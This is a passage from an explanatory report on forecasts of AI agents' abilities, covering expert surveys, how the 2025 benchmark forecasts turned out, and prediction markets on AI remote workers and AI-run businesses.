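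One question in the fourth wave, relevant to the AI-run business, asked when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a valuation of $10 billion or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance by the end of 2032, the public by 2031 and superforecasters by 2033. All three groups put the chance by the end of 2027 at 5%. Such a company would be worth at least $2 billion per employee, about 140 times the average at top AI companies at the time of the survey. People could still make every important decision there, and a valuation depends as much on investors' hopes as on what the software does.

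The experts' conditional median for AGI, LEAP's strictest milestone, is 2050, 20 years after their date for eight-hour software tasks. This gap is consistent with the late dates for whole occupations in the AI Impacts surveys. Superforecasters gave earlier dates than experts for both milestones, with 2047 for AGI, although experts expect more progress in most cases where the two groups disagree.

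The ninth wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered catastrophic risk, cybercrime and government restrictions on AI models instead of agents or remote work.

### Forecasts that depend on a test result

METR and the institute have also asked forecasters what future test results would imply about the pace of AI progress. In a pilot that METR reported soon after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. They gave one estimate without conditions and then another assuming that AI had passed certain tests by 2027.

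The pilot measured progress in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms. If a model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has increased fourfold. The forecasters had to say whether some two-year period before 2029 would contain as large an increase as the six years from 2018 to 2024. If effective compute had grown tenfold a year in those six years, it would have grown a millionfold, and matching that in two years would take a thousandfold increase each year.

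The experts' median unconditional forecast was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. If AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. METR concludes that such a result would resolve most of the disagreement between the groups. Neither group thought that AI beating people on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, would be very informative, partly because many already expected it by 2027.

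The experts' answer barely changed when they assumed a major advance in AI research, which is puzzling. Perhaps they already considered the advance likely, or thought that computing power would limit progress anyway. The superforecasters' answers imply an upper limit on how likely they thought the advance was. Someone who gives an 18% chance of acceleration if AI passes the test, and 8% overall, can't consistently give AI more than a 44% chance of passing (8/18). Medians may not follow this rule exactly, because the middle person may differ from one question to the next. In a group of eight, one or two people changing their answers can also move the median, and METR calls the results only suggestive.

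The experts and superforecasters agreed about acceleration but not about its consequences. The pilot asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year. For each event, the experts' median forecast was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher forecasts when they assumed a threefold acceleration, but a gap remained.

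By November 2026 there was some evidence on both halves of the conditional question. Newsroom America reports that METR had asked models to design new AI evaluations, an open-ended research task, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The same article gives METR's estimate that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. The pilot uses a different quantity, which compares a future two-year period with 2018 to 2024. METR's estimate is also hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

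## One-year forecasts of agent benchmarks and how they turned out

Most of LEAP's questions about agents will stay open for years. The AI Digest survey for 2025 asked about the end of that year, so the outcomes are already known for all its questions except one that lapsed.

### Who took part

Epoch AI reports that, among the 421 respondents, 80% of those with any experience in AI had five years or less. Nine in ten expected HLMI by 2040, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

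These views are common in the AI safety community, and recruitment helps explain why respondents held them. Most respondents came through the organizers' own channels. *Predict 2025 AI capabilities by Sunday* (Jonas_, 2025) also advertised the survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, where AI risk is a frequent topic.

The sample doesn't represent AI researchers in general or the public, but it is still useful for checking the forecasts of people who expect fast progress. If they had overestimated most of the 2025 results, that would be a reason to discount the dates they forecast for later milestones.

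### The benchmarks and the results

Four of the survey's benchmarks test agents:

- RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning problems, such as making a piece of code run faster. The starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1.
- SWE-bench Verified asks for repairs to real software projects.
- Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. The fastest human teams needed between 2 minutes and 25 hours per task.
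- OSWorld consists of short jobs in ordinary desktop and web applications. Computer science students completed 72.4% of the original set.

The table also includes the combined annualized revenue (one month's revenue times 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The last column shows the increase the median respondent expected as a percentage of the actual increase, so 100% would be a perfect forecast.

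| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Expected increase as a share of the actual one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |

Epoch AI concludes that forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks. That is fair for RE-Bench, where the forecast implied that AI would close most of the gap to the best human result of 1.27. It is generous for Cybench and OSWorld, where scores rose much more than the median respondent expected. The respondents, an optimistic group, expected too much only on SWE-bench Verified.

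Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating from low to medium for model autonomy, which covers abilities such as self-improvement and avoiding shutdown. The median forecast was 65%, and OpenAI gave o3-mini a medium rating within months. The rating is weaker evidence about agents than a benchmark score because OpenAI rates its own models.

### Why the forecasts missed

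A few dozen respondents explained their Cybench forecasts, and Epoch AI identified two likely mistakes in the explanations. Some respondents said the tasks were hard but didn't extend the existing trend in scores. Others expected labs to avoid publishing high scores because skill in hacking competitions might look like skill in cyberattacks and bring more scrutiny, but Anthropic published a high score.

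The survey also used an out-of-date baseline. It gave the record as 35%, but the US AI Safety Institute had already measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%, a result Binksmith and colleagues did not know about while the survey was running. The median forecast was 27 points above the stated record. Adding 27 points to 45% gives 72%, which would have halved the error. The old baseline probably explains at most that half, since some respondents may have picked a final score without thinking about the gain.

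The revenue question had a similar problem, because its figure for OpenAI dated from August 2024. Respondents saw a combined annualized revenue of $4.7 billion for the companies, but by the end of that year it was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure they saw, and the same multiple of the later figure would be about $22 billion. In proportional terms, the old baseline therefore accounts for roughly half of the miss. The other half comes from underestimating growth. Revenue rose 4.8-fold in 2025, while many respondents described extrapolating a doubling or tripling each year.

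Even the figures in the survey supported a higher forecast. OpenAI's annualized revenue had grown 2.8-fold in the ten months to August 2024, from $1.3 billion to $3.6 billion. Another 16 months of growth at that rate gives about $18 billion for December 2025. Anthropic's annualized revenue was on course to grow tenfold in the 15 months to the end of 2024, reaching $1 billion. Another year at that rate gives about $6 billion. The total is roughly $25 billion without xAI, which is closer to the outcome than to the median forecast. Epoch AI later found that simple exponential curves fit both companies' revenue very well, although those fits included data from after the survey.

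Few people seem to have misread the question as asking for the whole year's revenue. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue and two to the full year, while the rest were vague. Ajeya Cotra, who finished third overall, misread it and forecast $17 billion, which happened to be close to the companies' total revenue for 2025. The misreading probably made no difference, because Cotra concluded that the forecast had come from multiplying the survey's baseline. Although one of the most accurate respondents, Cotra made sizable errors in both directions, forecasting too little revenue and too much progress on nearly every benchmark.

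For SWE-bench Verified, respondents argued that labs worked hard to improve their scores, that the tasks suited the new reasoning models, and that scores tend to rise quickly toward the ceiling once they start climbing. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and finds the lower-than-forecast result slightly puzzling. But the forecast left almost no room for problems that a particular model happens to fail. All the models Epoch AI had tested had together solved 87% of the problems, so a single model would have had to beat that combined total to reach the forecast of 88%.

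### The effect of o3

OpenAI announced o3 about three weeks after the survey opened. According to the AI Futures Project, 138 of the 413 forecasters on the leaderboard answered before the announcement and 275 after it. The second group knew more, so the organizers also reported rankings within each group. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, for example, came 41st overall but eighth among those who answered before the announcement.

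The effect was clearest on FrontierMath, which tests mathematics rather than agents' work. The record jumped from 2% to about 24% with o3, already above early respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. The early median turned out to be about 30 percentage points too low and the later one about 10 points too high. The survey's overall median of 40% nearly matched the final 40.7%, but only because it combined these two groups. If more people had answered in the first three weeks, it would have been much less accurate.

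Something similar may have happened with the agent benchmarks, since Binksmith and colleagues found that later forecasts were generally higher. The organizers also updated the reference scores several weeks after opening the survey. Some people forecasting SWE-bench Verified therefore started from 55%, and others from the roughly 72% that OpenAI had announced for o3. The organizers later decided not to count o3's score, but it could still have influenced what respondents expected.

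### Whether people were too sure of themselves

Respondents could also give an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Slightly under four in ten of those who answered a benchmark question gave one. If people judge their uncertainty well, then over many questions about 80% of their intervals should contain the true value.

| Question | Intervals that contained the outcome |
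|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% |
| RE-Bench | 87% |
| OSWorld | 86% |
| Cybench | 70% |
| Revenue | 58% |

On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of respondents' ranges contained the actual result, almost exactly the share that should have. For FrontierMath, the figure was 77%. Respondents seem to have had a reasonable sense of how far benchmark scores might move, but they were much too confident about revenue, where more than 40% of the ranges missed.

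This is less evidence than you would expect from the number of respondents, because everyone who answered a question was forecasting the same result. The 130 intervals for Cybench amount to one test of the group, repeated with slightly different ranges. Five benchmark results from a single year also can't show whether the same people would be well calibrated in a year when progress stalled.

### Short and long timelines

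People who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. On the leaderboard, where scores run from about −6 to 2 and higher is better, the group with short timelines averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions and the group with long timelines averaged +0.059. If the groups were equally accurate, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 39% of the time.

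People who expected HLMI later forecast the benchmarks just as well as those who expected it sooner, so the results don't favor either date. This undercuts the AI Futures Project's inference that, because the forecasts were about right, AI is, naively, roughly on track for HLMI in 2030, the median respondent's date.

Even an accurate benchmark forecast does not show how much the benchmark matters. Two people can agree that agents will soon repair 80% of the software problems in a test and still disagree by decades about when an agent could hold a programmer's job. Epoch AI illustrates this with two forecasters. Eli Lifland, one of the survey's organizers, had a median date for AGI of around 2031, while Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, has argued publicly that it will take decades. An important part of their disagreement is how much benchmark progress indicates about broader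 abilities.

Staff of the AI Futures Project, which is known for short timelines, did well overall. Jonas Vollmer came 10th and Thomas Larsen 16th. They and Kokotajlo did particularly well on Cybench. Vollmer's worst result relative to other forecasters was on SWE-bench Verified, while Larsen's and Kokotajlo's were on RE-Bench. All three had expected faster progress on those benchmarks than occurred. Lifland stayed anonymous on the leaderboard because he was in charge of the resolutions and the scoring method.

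### Settling the 2025 questions

The survey's forecast of 1.1 on RE-Bench looks like its best forecast of agent performance, but the question asked about all seven tasks. The deciding score of 1.13 is Gemini 3 Pro's average on only five. If the model had made no progress on the other two, its seven-task average would have been 0.81. To score between 1.0 and 1.2 overall, it would have needed to average between about 0.7 and 1.4 on those two. That is plausible for a model averaging 1.13 elsewhere, but nobody had measured it. Epoch AI adds that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if someone had tested them, in which case the forecast was too low.

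Cotra notes that Anthropic had reimplemented only 39 of the 40 Cybench tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of them, or 82%. Counting the missing task as a failure would lower the score to 80%, which hardly changes the forecast error.

OSWorld's result changed more, from 66.3% when Epoch AI first published its analysis to 72.6% later. The first score was about six points above the median forecast, and the revision doubled that error. The tasks had also changed. A major update in July 2025 altered most of them, the developers later revised 10% of the instructions, and another 10% of the tasks depend on live websites. The final score is just above the students' 72.4%, but the students had worked on the original tasks, so the comparison doesn't show that AI had caught up with them.

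The question about persuasion lapsed because OpenAI stopped tracking that risk under its new framework. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected the question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats to lapse too, because OpenAI now tracked those risks differently, but they eventually resolved it as "yes". Epoch AI writes that GPT-5.2 seems to have met the original standard of meaningfully helping people with basic training create such a threat.

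With so few questions, this decision by the organizers determines whether the risk forecasts score better than answering 50% every time. The median forecasts were 65% for autonomy, 60% for cybersecurity and 30% for the weapons question, and all three events happened. Their Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Without the weapons question, it would be 0.14.

SWE-bench Verified lost credibility only after the survey ended. According to Epoch AI's benchmark page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark no longer had much value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the automatic tests OpenAI audited rejected correct fixes. Seeing problems in training raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so it isn't clear whether 80.9% is too high or too low. Epoch AI had earlier doubted that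 faulty problems explained why scores stopped near 80%, citing estimates that only 5% to 10% were flawed. OpenAI's audit makes that explanation more plausible. The forecast still counts as an overestimate under the survey's rules, but it is weak evidence that respondents overestimated what agents could do.

### The questions for 2026

The AI Futures Project announced the second survey eight days before it closed on January 25, 2026, so the announcement contains no median forecasts from respondents. Cotra's forecasts and early prices on Manifold markets that copied the questions give some idea of what people expected, but neither can replace the survey's median.

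| Measure at the end of 2026 | Forecast early in the year | Latest result by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the Remote Labor Index | About 30% (Manifold) | 15.8% |
| Doubling time of METR's time horizon | Just under 4 months (Manifold) | About 4 months |
| Highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 169 (Cotra), about 172 (Manifold) | 174 |

The Remote Labor Index, the benchmark of freelance projects, most closely resembles the remote job. A score of 15.8% means that agents met the standard on about 38 of its 240 projects. Manifold traders gave roughly even odds that the best score would be at least 30%. Agents would need ten more successful projects to reach 20%, so a final score between 10% and 20% looks likely, though a new model released in December could still change that.

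The time-horizon question asks how fast the horizon is growing rather than how long it gets. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* includes a trader's summary of the method. The organizers take every model that set a record in the 12 months up to the latest record, plot the logarithm of its time horizon against its release date and draw the best-fitting straight line:

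doubling time = ln 2 / slope of the line

A single measurement can change the estimated doubling time considerably. If four record-setting models appeared at equal intervals over a year with horizons of 5, 10, 20 and 40 hours, the doubling time would be four months. If the last horizon were 80 hours instead, it would be about 3.1 months. One trader calculated that the doubling time would have been 3.7 months if METR had stopped publishing after Claude Opus 4.6. The question is still open, because another record, or a decision not to count results from METR's new tasks, could change the answer.

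The Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks into one number, so it measures general ability more than agents' work. It stood at 154 when Cotra forecast 169, which was almost exactly what its recent growth of 15.5 points a year implied. Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reports a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, so the final result will be above Cotra's forecast unless Epoch AI rescales the index. The outcome of Manifold's market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* is less certain, because it puts scores from 170 up to but not including 175 in one range, and a one-point improvement in December would change the winning answer.

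The new survey also asks about revenue. Cotra's forecast for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $110 billion in combined annualized revenue in December 2026, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. Adding up the companies' figures will be harder this time because SpaceX has acquired xAI and the other two companies count sales through cloud platforms differently. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* explains that Anthropic reports the full amount customers pay, while OpenAI reports only the share it receives.

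## Prediction markets and forecasting platforms on remote jobs and businesses

AI Digest's survey for 2026 closed in January, so its forecasts don't reflect anything that has happened since. Forecasting platforms let people revise their forecasts at any time, and anyone can propose questions the survey didn't include. Metaculus and Manifold both have questions about AI holding remote jobs and running businesses, though most have few participants.

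### How each platform produces a number

Metaculus uses each person's latest forecast and gives more weight to recent ones. The *n*th oldest forecast gets a weight proportional to e^√n. With 57 forecasters, the newest forecast counts about 700 times as much as the oldest, and the ten newest carry about 55% of the total weight. On a yes-or-no question, Metaculus publishes the weighted median, which has half the weight on either side. On a question about a date or a quantity, it averages everyone's probability distributions, much as Grace and colleagues averaged their respondents' curves.

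The weighting stops old forecasts from dominating after their authors lose interest. It also means the figure for a question with dozens of forecasters can depend mostly on about ten of them.

Manifold's play currency is called mana, and new users get 1,000 for free. A trader there doesn't need anyone to take the other side of a bet, because each question has a pool of "yes" and "no" shares. A share pays 1 mana if its side wins. On a question that opened at 50%, two rules set the price:

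- The number of "yes" shares in the pool times the number of "no" shares is the same after a bet as before it.
- The price of "yes" is the number of "no" shares divided by the total number of shares.

Suppose the pool has 100 shares of each kind and a trader bets 50 mana on "yes". Manifold turns the mana into 50 "yes" and 50 "no" shares and adds them to the pool, which now has 150 of each. To bring the product back to 10,000, it gives the trader 83.3 "yes" shares and keeps 66.7. The price of "yes" rises from 50% to 150/216.7, or 69%. In a pool with 1,000 shares of each kind, the same bet would raise the price to only 52.4%.

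Kalshi and Polymarket match traders with one another instead. Someone who offers 30 cents for "yes" needs another trader willing to pay 70 cents for "no". If nobody is interested in a question, these exchanges have no meaningful price for it, while Manifold still displays a price.

Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers or Takers*, analyzed more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts and found that prices are informative and become more accurate as closing approaches. They also found a favorite-longshot bias, in which cheap contracts pay out less often than their prices imply and expensive ones more often. If Manifold has the same bias, its small probabilities for dramatic AI milestones are probably too high.

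### Real money and AI agents

An incomplete search of exchange listings found no real-money contract on an AI agent finishing a whole job or running a business, though one may exist. The closest match was a Polymarket contract about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Traders bet on whether a lawsuit against a human, with a Moltbook agent as the plaintiff, would be filed in a US court by February 28, 2026. According to Struct's *Moltbook AI agent sues a human by Feb 28*, the contract had 1,372 traders and a volume of $663,000.

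The contract tested very little of what an agent can do. The filing alone was enough for a "yes", whether or not the court recognized the agent as a person, and the rules didn't require the agent to prepare the case. But traders could expect an answer within weeks, from a public record. A question about an AI holding a remote job would tie up traders' money for longer, and its result would be easier to dispute.

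Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* counts 2,821 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket that track risks such as wars and bank failures, with a median trading volume of $82,000. A general reluctance to list strange or improbable events therefore probably doesn't explain the shortage of contracts on AI agents.

### A remote worker by the end of 2027

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a "drop-in remote worker" by about 2027. Spoke's newsletter issue *#43* summarizes the idea as an AI that a company onboards like a human hire. It would use Slack and other software and work independently on large projects for weeks at a time. One commenter on Manifold credits Ajeya Cotra with describing the concept first.

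Manifold's *Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?* is separate from the drop-in worker market with the long list of clarifications. It resolves "yes" if the public knows by December 24, 2027 that some organization has built a system roughly equivalent to the one Aschenbrenner described, even if it is only for internal use. The market's creator will accept Aschenbrenner's verdict if he gives one, and will otherwise decide.

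The price on Manifold was 54% with 167 traders, later 63% with 178, and then 61% with 187 in December 2024. That last price is the most recent one found. It is two years old and predates the first published Remote Labor Index score by about ten months.

That price partly reflects how traders expect the judge to rule. One trader pointed out that Aschenbrenner has some incentive to confirm his own prediction, and asked how much forecasts would change if the market's creator decided alone. Another replied that their forecast would fall from about 60% to about 50%. That trader's figures imply that Aschenbrenner would say "yes" in about a fifth of the cases in which the creator would say "no" (10 points out of 50), assuming he never says "no" when the creator would say "yes".

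Traders also disagreed about what they were forecasting. One thought that an AI software engineer would be much easier to build than a general-purpose remote worker. Another bet on "no" because they expected AI workers to need far more feedback than a new employee, and thought firms might have to write detailed files explaining each job role and keep correcting them. This trader expected that replacing half of all knowledge workers would then take years, because new companies would have to outcompete the old ones. A third replied that a system used only inside one company would satisfy the criteria, so the rest of the economy wouldn't have to change by 2027. That reading fits the written rules better, although an AI that needs so much support might not be "drop-in".

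The probability is very different when a market requires adoption. Manifold's *Will AI automate all remote jobs* resolves "yes" only if, by January 1, 2027, AI has fully automated every remote job that doesn't legally require a person, with the systems on sale and in use at scale. About 19 traders put the probability at 6% in July 2025. With less than four weeks left, "no" is almost certain, and even 6% was probably too high for such an extreme condition.

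Two Metaculus questions are about how much of people's work AI will take over. In one, *What percent of U.S. remote workers will delegate complex (>1hr independent tasks)* (2024), remote workers count as delegating if they hand AI such tasks at least three times a week in 2030. The combined forecast of 20 people has a median of 84% of U.S. remote workers, with its middle half between about 66% and 93%.

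Metaculus' *What % of current workers will be replaced by AI systems* is about AI doing jobs from end to end in 2030, and the estimate from 15 forecasters is 9.75%. The two answers are compatible because a person could give an AI three hour-long tasks every week and still spend most of the week choosing tasks, checking results and talking to colleagues. Even near-universal delegation would be weak evidence of when AI could do the remote job alone.

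The delegation question is about 2030 but is set to resolve on December 31, 2029, before that year begins. Forecasters could enter answers only between October 30 and November 21, 2024, so the 84% cannot reflect later progress. There is also no obvious source that counts how often remote workers delegate tasks of this length.

### Prices on the Remote Labor Index

Traders can bet on published scores from the Remote Labor Index. The latest official score is 15.8%, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, on a leaderboard Scale Labs had published by July 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. A search found no newer scores.

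Some reports gave Fable 5 a score of 16.1%, which corresponds to 35 successes in 218 projects. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 explains in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that US export controls interrupted the evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects. A score of 15.8% corresponds to about 38 successes in all 240, so the model seems to have succeeded on about three of the last 22.

In an early-2026 copy, Manifold's market on the year's best Remote Labor Index score, which had about 20 traders, gave a 4% chance to a score of 80% or more. Manifold's *In what year will Remote Labor Index automation rate reaches 80%?*, which had about seven traders, gave a 9% chance to the index first reaching that level in 2026. These are almost the same event unless the index had already reached 80% in 2025, so the prices should match.

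At those prices, a trader could have bought 100 "yes" shares in the first market for 4 mana and 100 "no" shares on 2026 in the second for 91 mana. The "yes" shares would pay 100 mana if the index reached 80% in 2026, and the "no" shares would pay 100 mana if it didn't. Either way, the trader would spend 95 mana and collect 100.

The gap may have survived because traders had little reason to close it. A user who started with 1,000 free mana would have made a profit of about 5, and the stake would have stayed locked until the question resolved. Only about 290 mana had been traded in the smaller market, so even a modest bet could have moved its price enough to remove the profit. The two copies may also come from different dates, since the smaller market still gave 2025 a 2% chance.

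The year market uses whatever score the official leaderboard shows, while AI Digest's rules also limit what the AI may spend. That limit could matter even at scores well below 80%. For Fable 5's score of 15.8%, AI Digest's formula gives an average allowance per project no higher than the price of the most expensive project in the cheapest 15.8%. That price is at most the $200 median and could be much lower. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for the other new models. If the relevant price were $50, Fable 5 might have exceeded its allowance. Without its score, the best result would be Opus 4.8's 8.3%, which falls in a range that traders had given a 6% chance. Eli Lifland will probably accept the official 15.8%, because the criteria name the official releases as the source.

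The year market also implied a 65% probability that the index would reach 80% in 2027. The best score was then only about 2.5%, but later results make the forecast more plausible. Between late October 2025 and July 2026, the ratio of successes to failures grew about sevenfold. If it kept growing at that rate, the index would reach 80% around August 2027. This extrapolation uses only two points, and part of the increase came from a better setup. The original tests allowed $30 per project. The newer ones had larger budgets, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI agent that criticized the work until it approved it or the money ran out.

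METR's time horizons are little help in forecasting the index, since the Center for AI Safety found that AI's success rate didn't fall as projects took people longer. AI couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but in minutes it finished some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours. Unofficial scores from automated graders can also mislead traders. The center built a grader and tuned it on older models, but it gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, while human judges gave 6.25%.

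Even a score of 80% on the index wouldn't show that AI could hold the remote job. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the index's projects are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to imply that AI can automate whole digital professions. The index also leaves out work that involves talking to clients, such as customer service and tutoring.

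### Turning $100,000 into $1 million

The best-known forecasting question about an AI-run business comes from Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of the AI company Inflection. In MIT Technology Review in July 2023, he proposed a "Modern Turing Test", in which an AI gets $100,000 and has a few months to make $1 million on a retail website. The AI would have to design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run marketing campaigns. A person could approve various steps, open a bank account and sign documents.

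Spirit59's Metaculus question *Will AI successfully act on the instruction, "Go make $1 million"* (2024) is whether an AI will do this before 2030. An October 2024 copy shows a 13% probability from 57 forecasters. Metaculus also showed 16.3% from the same number of forecasters, and the latest copy shows 17.8% from 58.

The median barely changed, but the spread of forecasts widened considerably. When the median was 16.3%, the middle half of the weighted forecasts ran from 3% to 30%. When it was 17.8%, the middle half ran from 8% to 61%, so a quarter of the weight was on forecasts of at least 61%. Only one person had joined in between, so either others revised their answers or a few recent forecasts carried a lot of weight.

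Manifold's *Will AI make a net income of at least $1 mln* uses the same test, but its wording is stricter about money and looser about time. The AI must earn at least $1 million in net income within 12 months, starting from no more than $100,000. It can hire people or ask for their opinions, but it must make the final decisions. The system's owners can do whatever the law requires a human to do.

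Defining "make" as "net income" rather than sales means that a shop that keeps 10% of its sales as profit needs $10 million in sales, instead of $1 million, to "make" $1 million. The time limit also matters. To turn $100,000 into $1.1 million (the original stake plus the profit) in a year, a business that reinvests everything has to grow by 22% a month. If "a few months" means four, it has to grow by 82% a month.

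About 11 traders gave the Manifold version a 15% chance by August 2026. Metaculus forecasters gave the original nearly the same chance by the end of 2029, although the extra three years should make success considerably more likely. The Manifold version allows a longer period for earning the money, which may explain some of the similarity, but probably neither group compared its answer with the other's.

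Some direct evidence comes from small shops. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose products, set prices and dealt with customers, while people restocked the shelves. The shop lost money, partly because customers talked Claude into discounts and it sold some items below cost. Newer models with better tools did better in a second phase later that year, although staff could still talk them into bad deals.

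These trials involved a tiny fraction of the $100,000 in Suleyman's test, and most of the customers worked in the same building. They show that an agent can handle ordering and pricing and still fail at running a business because of poor judgment. They don't show how a late-2026 model would do with an online store. Avoiding losses is also a much easier goal than a tenfold return.

### One-person companies and AI chief executives

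Questions about one-person companies measure something different, because a human founder can make every decision. Manifold's market on which one-person company will first reach a $1 billion valuation had only about two traders. The valuation can come from a funding round, a private share sale or the stock market. A commenter reported that Polsia, which has a single founder, had raised money at a $250 million valuation.

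Manifold's *Will there be a billion-dollar company with only one person by 2040?* has much stricter criteria. The company must trade on the New York Stock Exchange, so a private company worth $1 billion would count in the first market but not in this one. It also must never have had a full-time employee apart from its founder, and it can't have outsourced its core activities. About 39 traders put the probability at 37%.

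Commenters on the stricter question also proposed precedents from before modern AI agents. One was Yearn Finance, a cryptocurrency project worth about $3 billion in 2021, which a commenter said one developer had built and launched. If that counts as a one-person company, such a company can reach that valuation without AI. The valuation would be evidence of high demand for something one person made, and forecasters would need to know who or what did the work to learn anything about agents.

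Another Metaculus question is about when a large company will openly have an AI chief executive. The forecast was January 2082 in the 2024 Spirit59 copy and August 2053 in the later Metaculus copy. It moved more than 28 years earlier, while the forecast on the retail question rose by less than five percentage points. The two changes may be consistent, because small changes in people's probabilities can shift a distant date by decades. The chief executive forecast also depends on whether a company's owners would accept an AI in charge and say so publicly, which could take much longer than building an AI that could do the job.

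### What thin trading and distant deadlines do to a price

A price from seven or eleven traders may reflect little more than one person's opinion. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a question on which several thousand people had staked $6 million, and argues that they had probably reached the best estimate that existing knowledge allowed. A small market could still be accurate if one informed trader corrected its price. *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement* describes people with inside knowledge betting on Manifold before the statement came out, and cites data suggesting that the site's prices are very accurate overall. This is a good reason to take Manifold seriously, but overall accuracy is measured across thousands of questions, most of them unlike these. The mismatch between 4% and 9% shows that at least one of the two prices was wrong and nobody had corrected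 it.

Such corrections are less attractive when they tie up a trader's funds, especially for several years. A trader who locks up mana until 2030 loses no interest but can't use that mana on questions that resolve next month. Real-money exchanges can reduce the problem by paying interest on open positions, as Kalshi does. Metaculus avoids it because forecasters there don't stake any funds.

Forecasts with no money at stake also have a weakness on long-range questions. Readers of Astral Codex Ten discussed a question about whether Metaculus would still exist in 2030. The best strategy for earning points was to answer 99% regardless of one's actual belief, because a site that had closed couldn't take points away. A question about an AI chief executive in 2053 has a milder version of this problem. Few forecasters can expect the site to score them on it, so they have less reason to research the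 question or update their answers. But they also have less reason to exaggerate for a prize, and even a careless long-range estimate records what interested people believed at the time.

A market creator who also judges the outcome adds another source of error. The creator of the first one-person company market will decide whether contractors are a substitute for employees, and may bet on the outcome. Traders who know the rules can adjust for this, as the drop-in worker trader did by adding ten points for Aschenbrenner. But an outside reader can't tell how much of a price comes from such adjustments.

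Disputes also arise on exchanges, where the market's creator doesn't decide the outcome. Two users sued Polymarket in July 2026 over a contract on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by the end of May. According to The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* (2026), they held "yes" shares and argued that Strategy's own regulatory filing, the agreed source, had disclosed a sale. An exchange would find it even harder to rule on whether an AI "roughly equates" to a remote worker than on whether a company sold bitcoin.

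### Which questions have resolved

None of these questions has a resolution that could be confirmed. Two are past their deadlines, and the next two close within weeks.

| Question | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moltbook agent sues a human (Polymarket) | February 28, 2026 | Deadline passed, no outcome found |
| AI earns $1 million in net income from retail (Manifold) | August 2026 | Deadline passed, no outcome found |
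| Best Remote Labor Index score in 2026 (Manifold) | December 31, 2026 | Open, with a best score of 15.8% |
| AI automates all remote jobs (Manifold) | January 1, 2027 | Open, almost certainly "no" |
| Drop-in remote AI worker (Manifold) | December 24, 2027 | Open |
| Remote workers delegate hour-long tasks (Metaculus) | December 31, 2029 | Closed to forecasts, awaiting a result |
| AI makes $1 million from $100,000 (Metaculus) | Before January 1, 2030 | Open |
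| Remote Labor Index reaches 80% (Manifold) | End of 2030 | Open |
| One-person billion-dollar listed company (Manifold) | 2040 | Open |

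## Wagers and dated predictions by individuals

Unlike a respondent to the AI Impacts survey, who gives a date and hears nothing more about it, someone who bets on a date has an opponent who will question the wording beforehand and claim the winnings if the prediction is wrong. Both sides stake something, if only their reputations, and the result is public.

However, a wager records the views of only two people, who disagree strongly enough to say so in public. They choose the question because they disagree about it, so at least one of them may be unusually wrong on that point. A person who publishes and scores their own predictions provides only one view and has no opponent.

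### The wager on olympiad gold

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for high school students. In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both study the risks of advanced AI, argued about when an AI would earn a gold-medal score. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) gives their forecasts for the olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance of gold below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

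The stake was "epistemic credit", measured in bits. One bit doubles the weight that an observer gives to one person's views relative to the other's:

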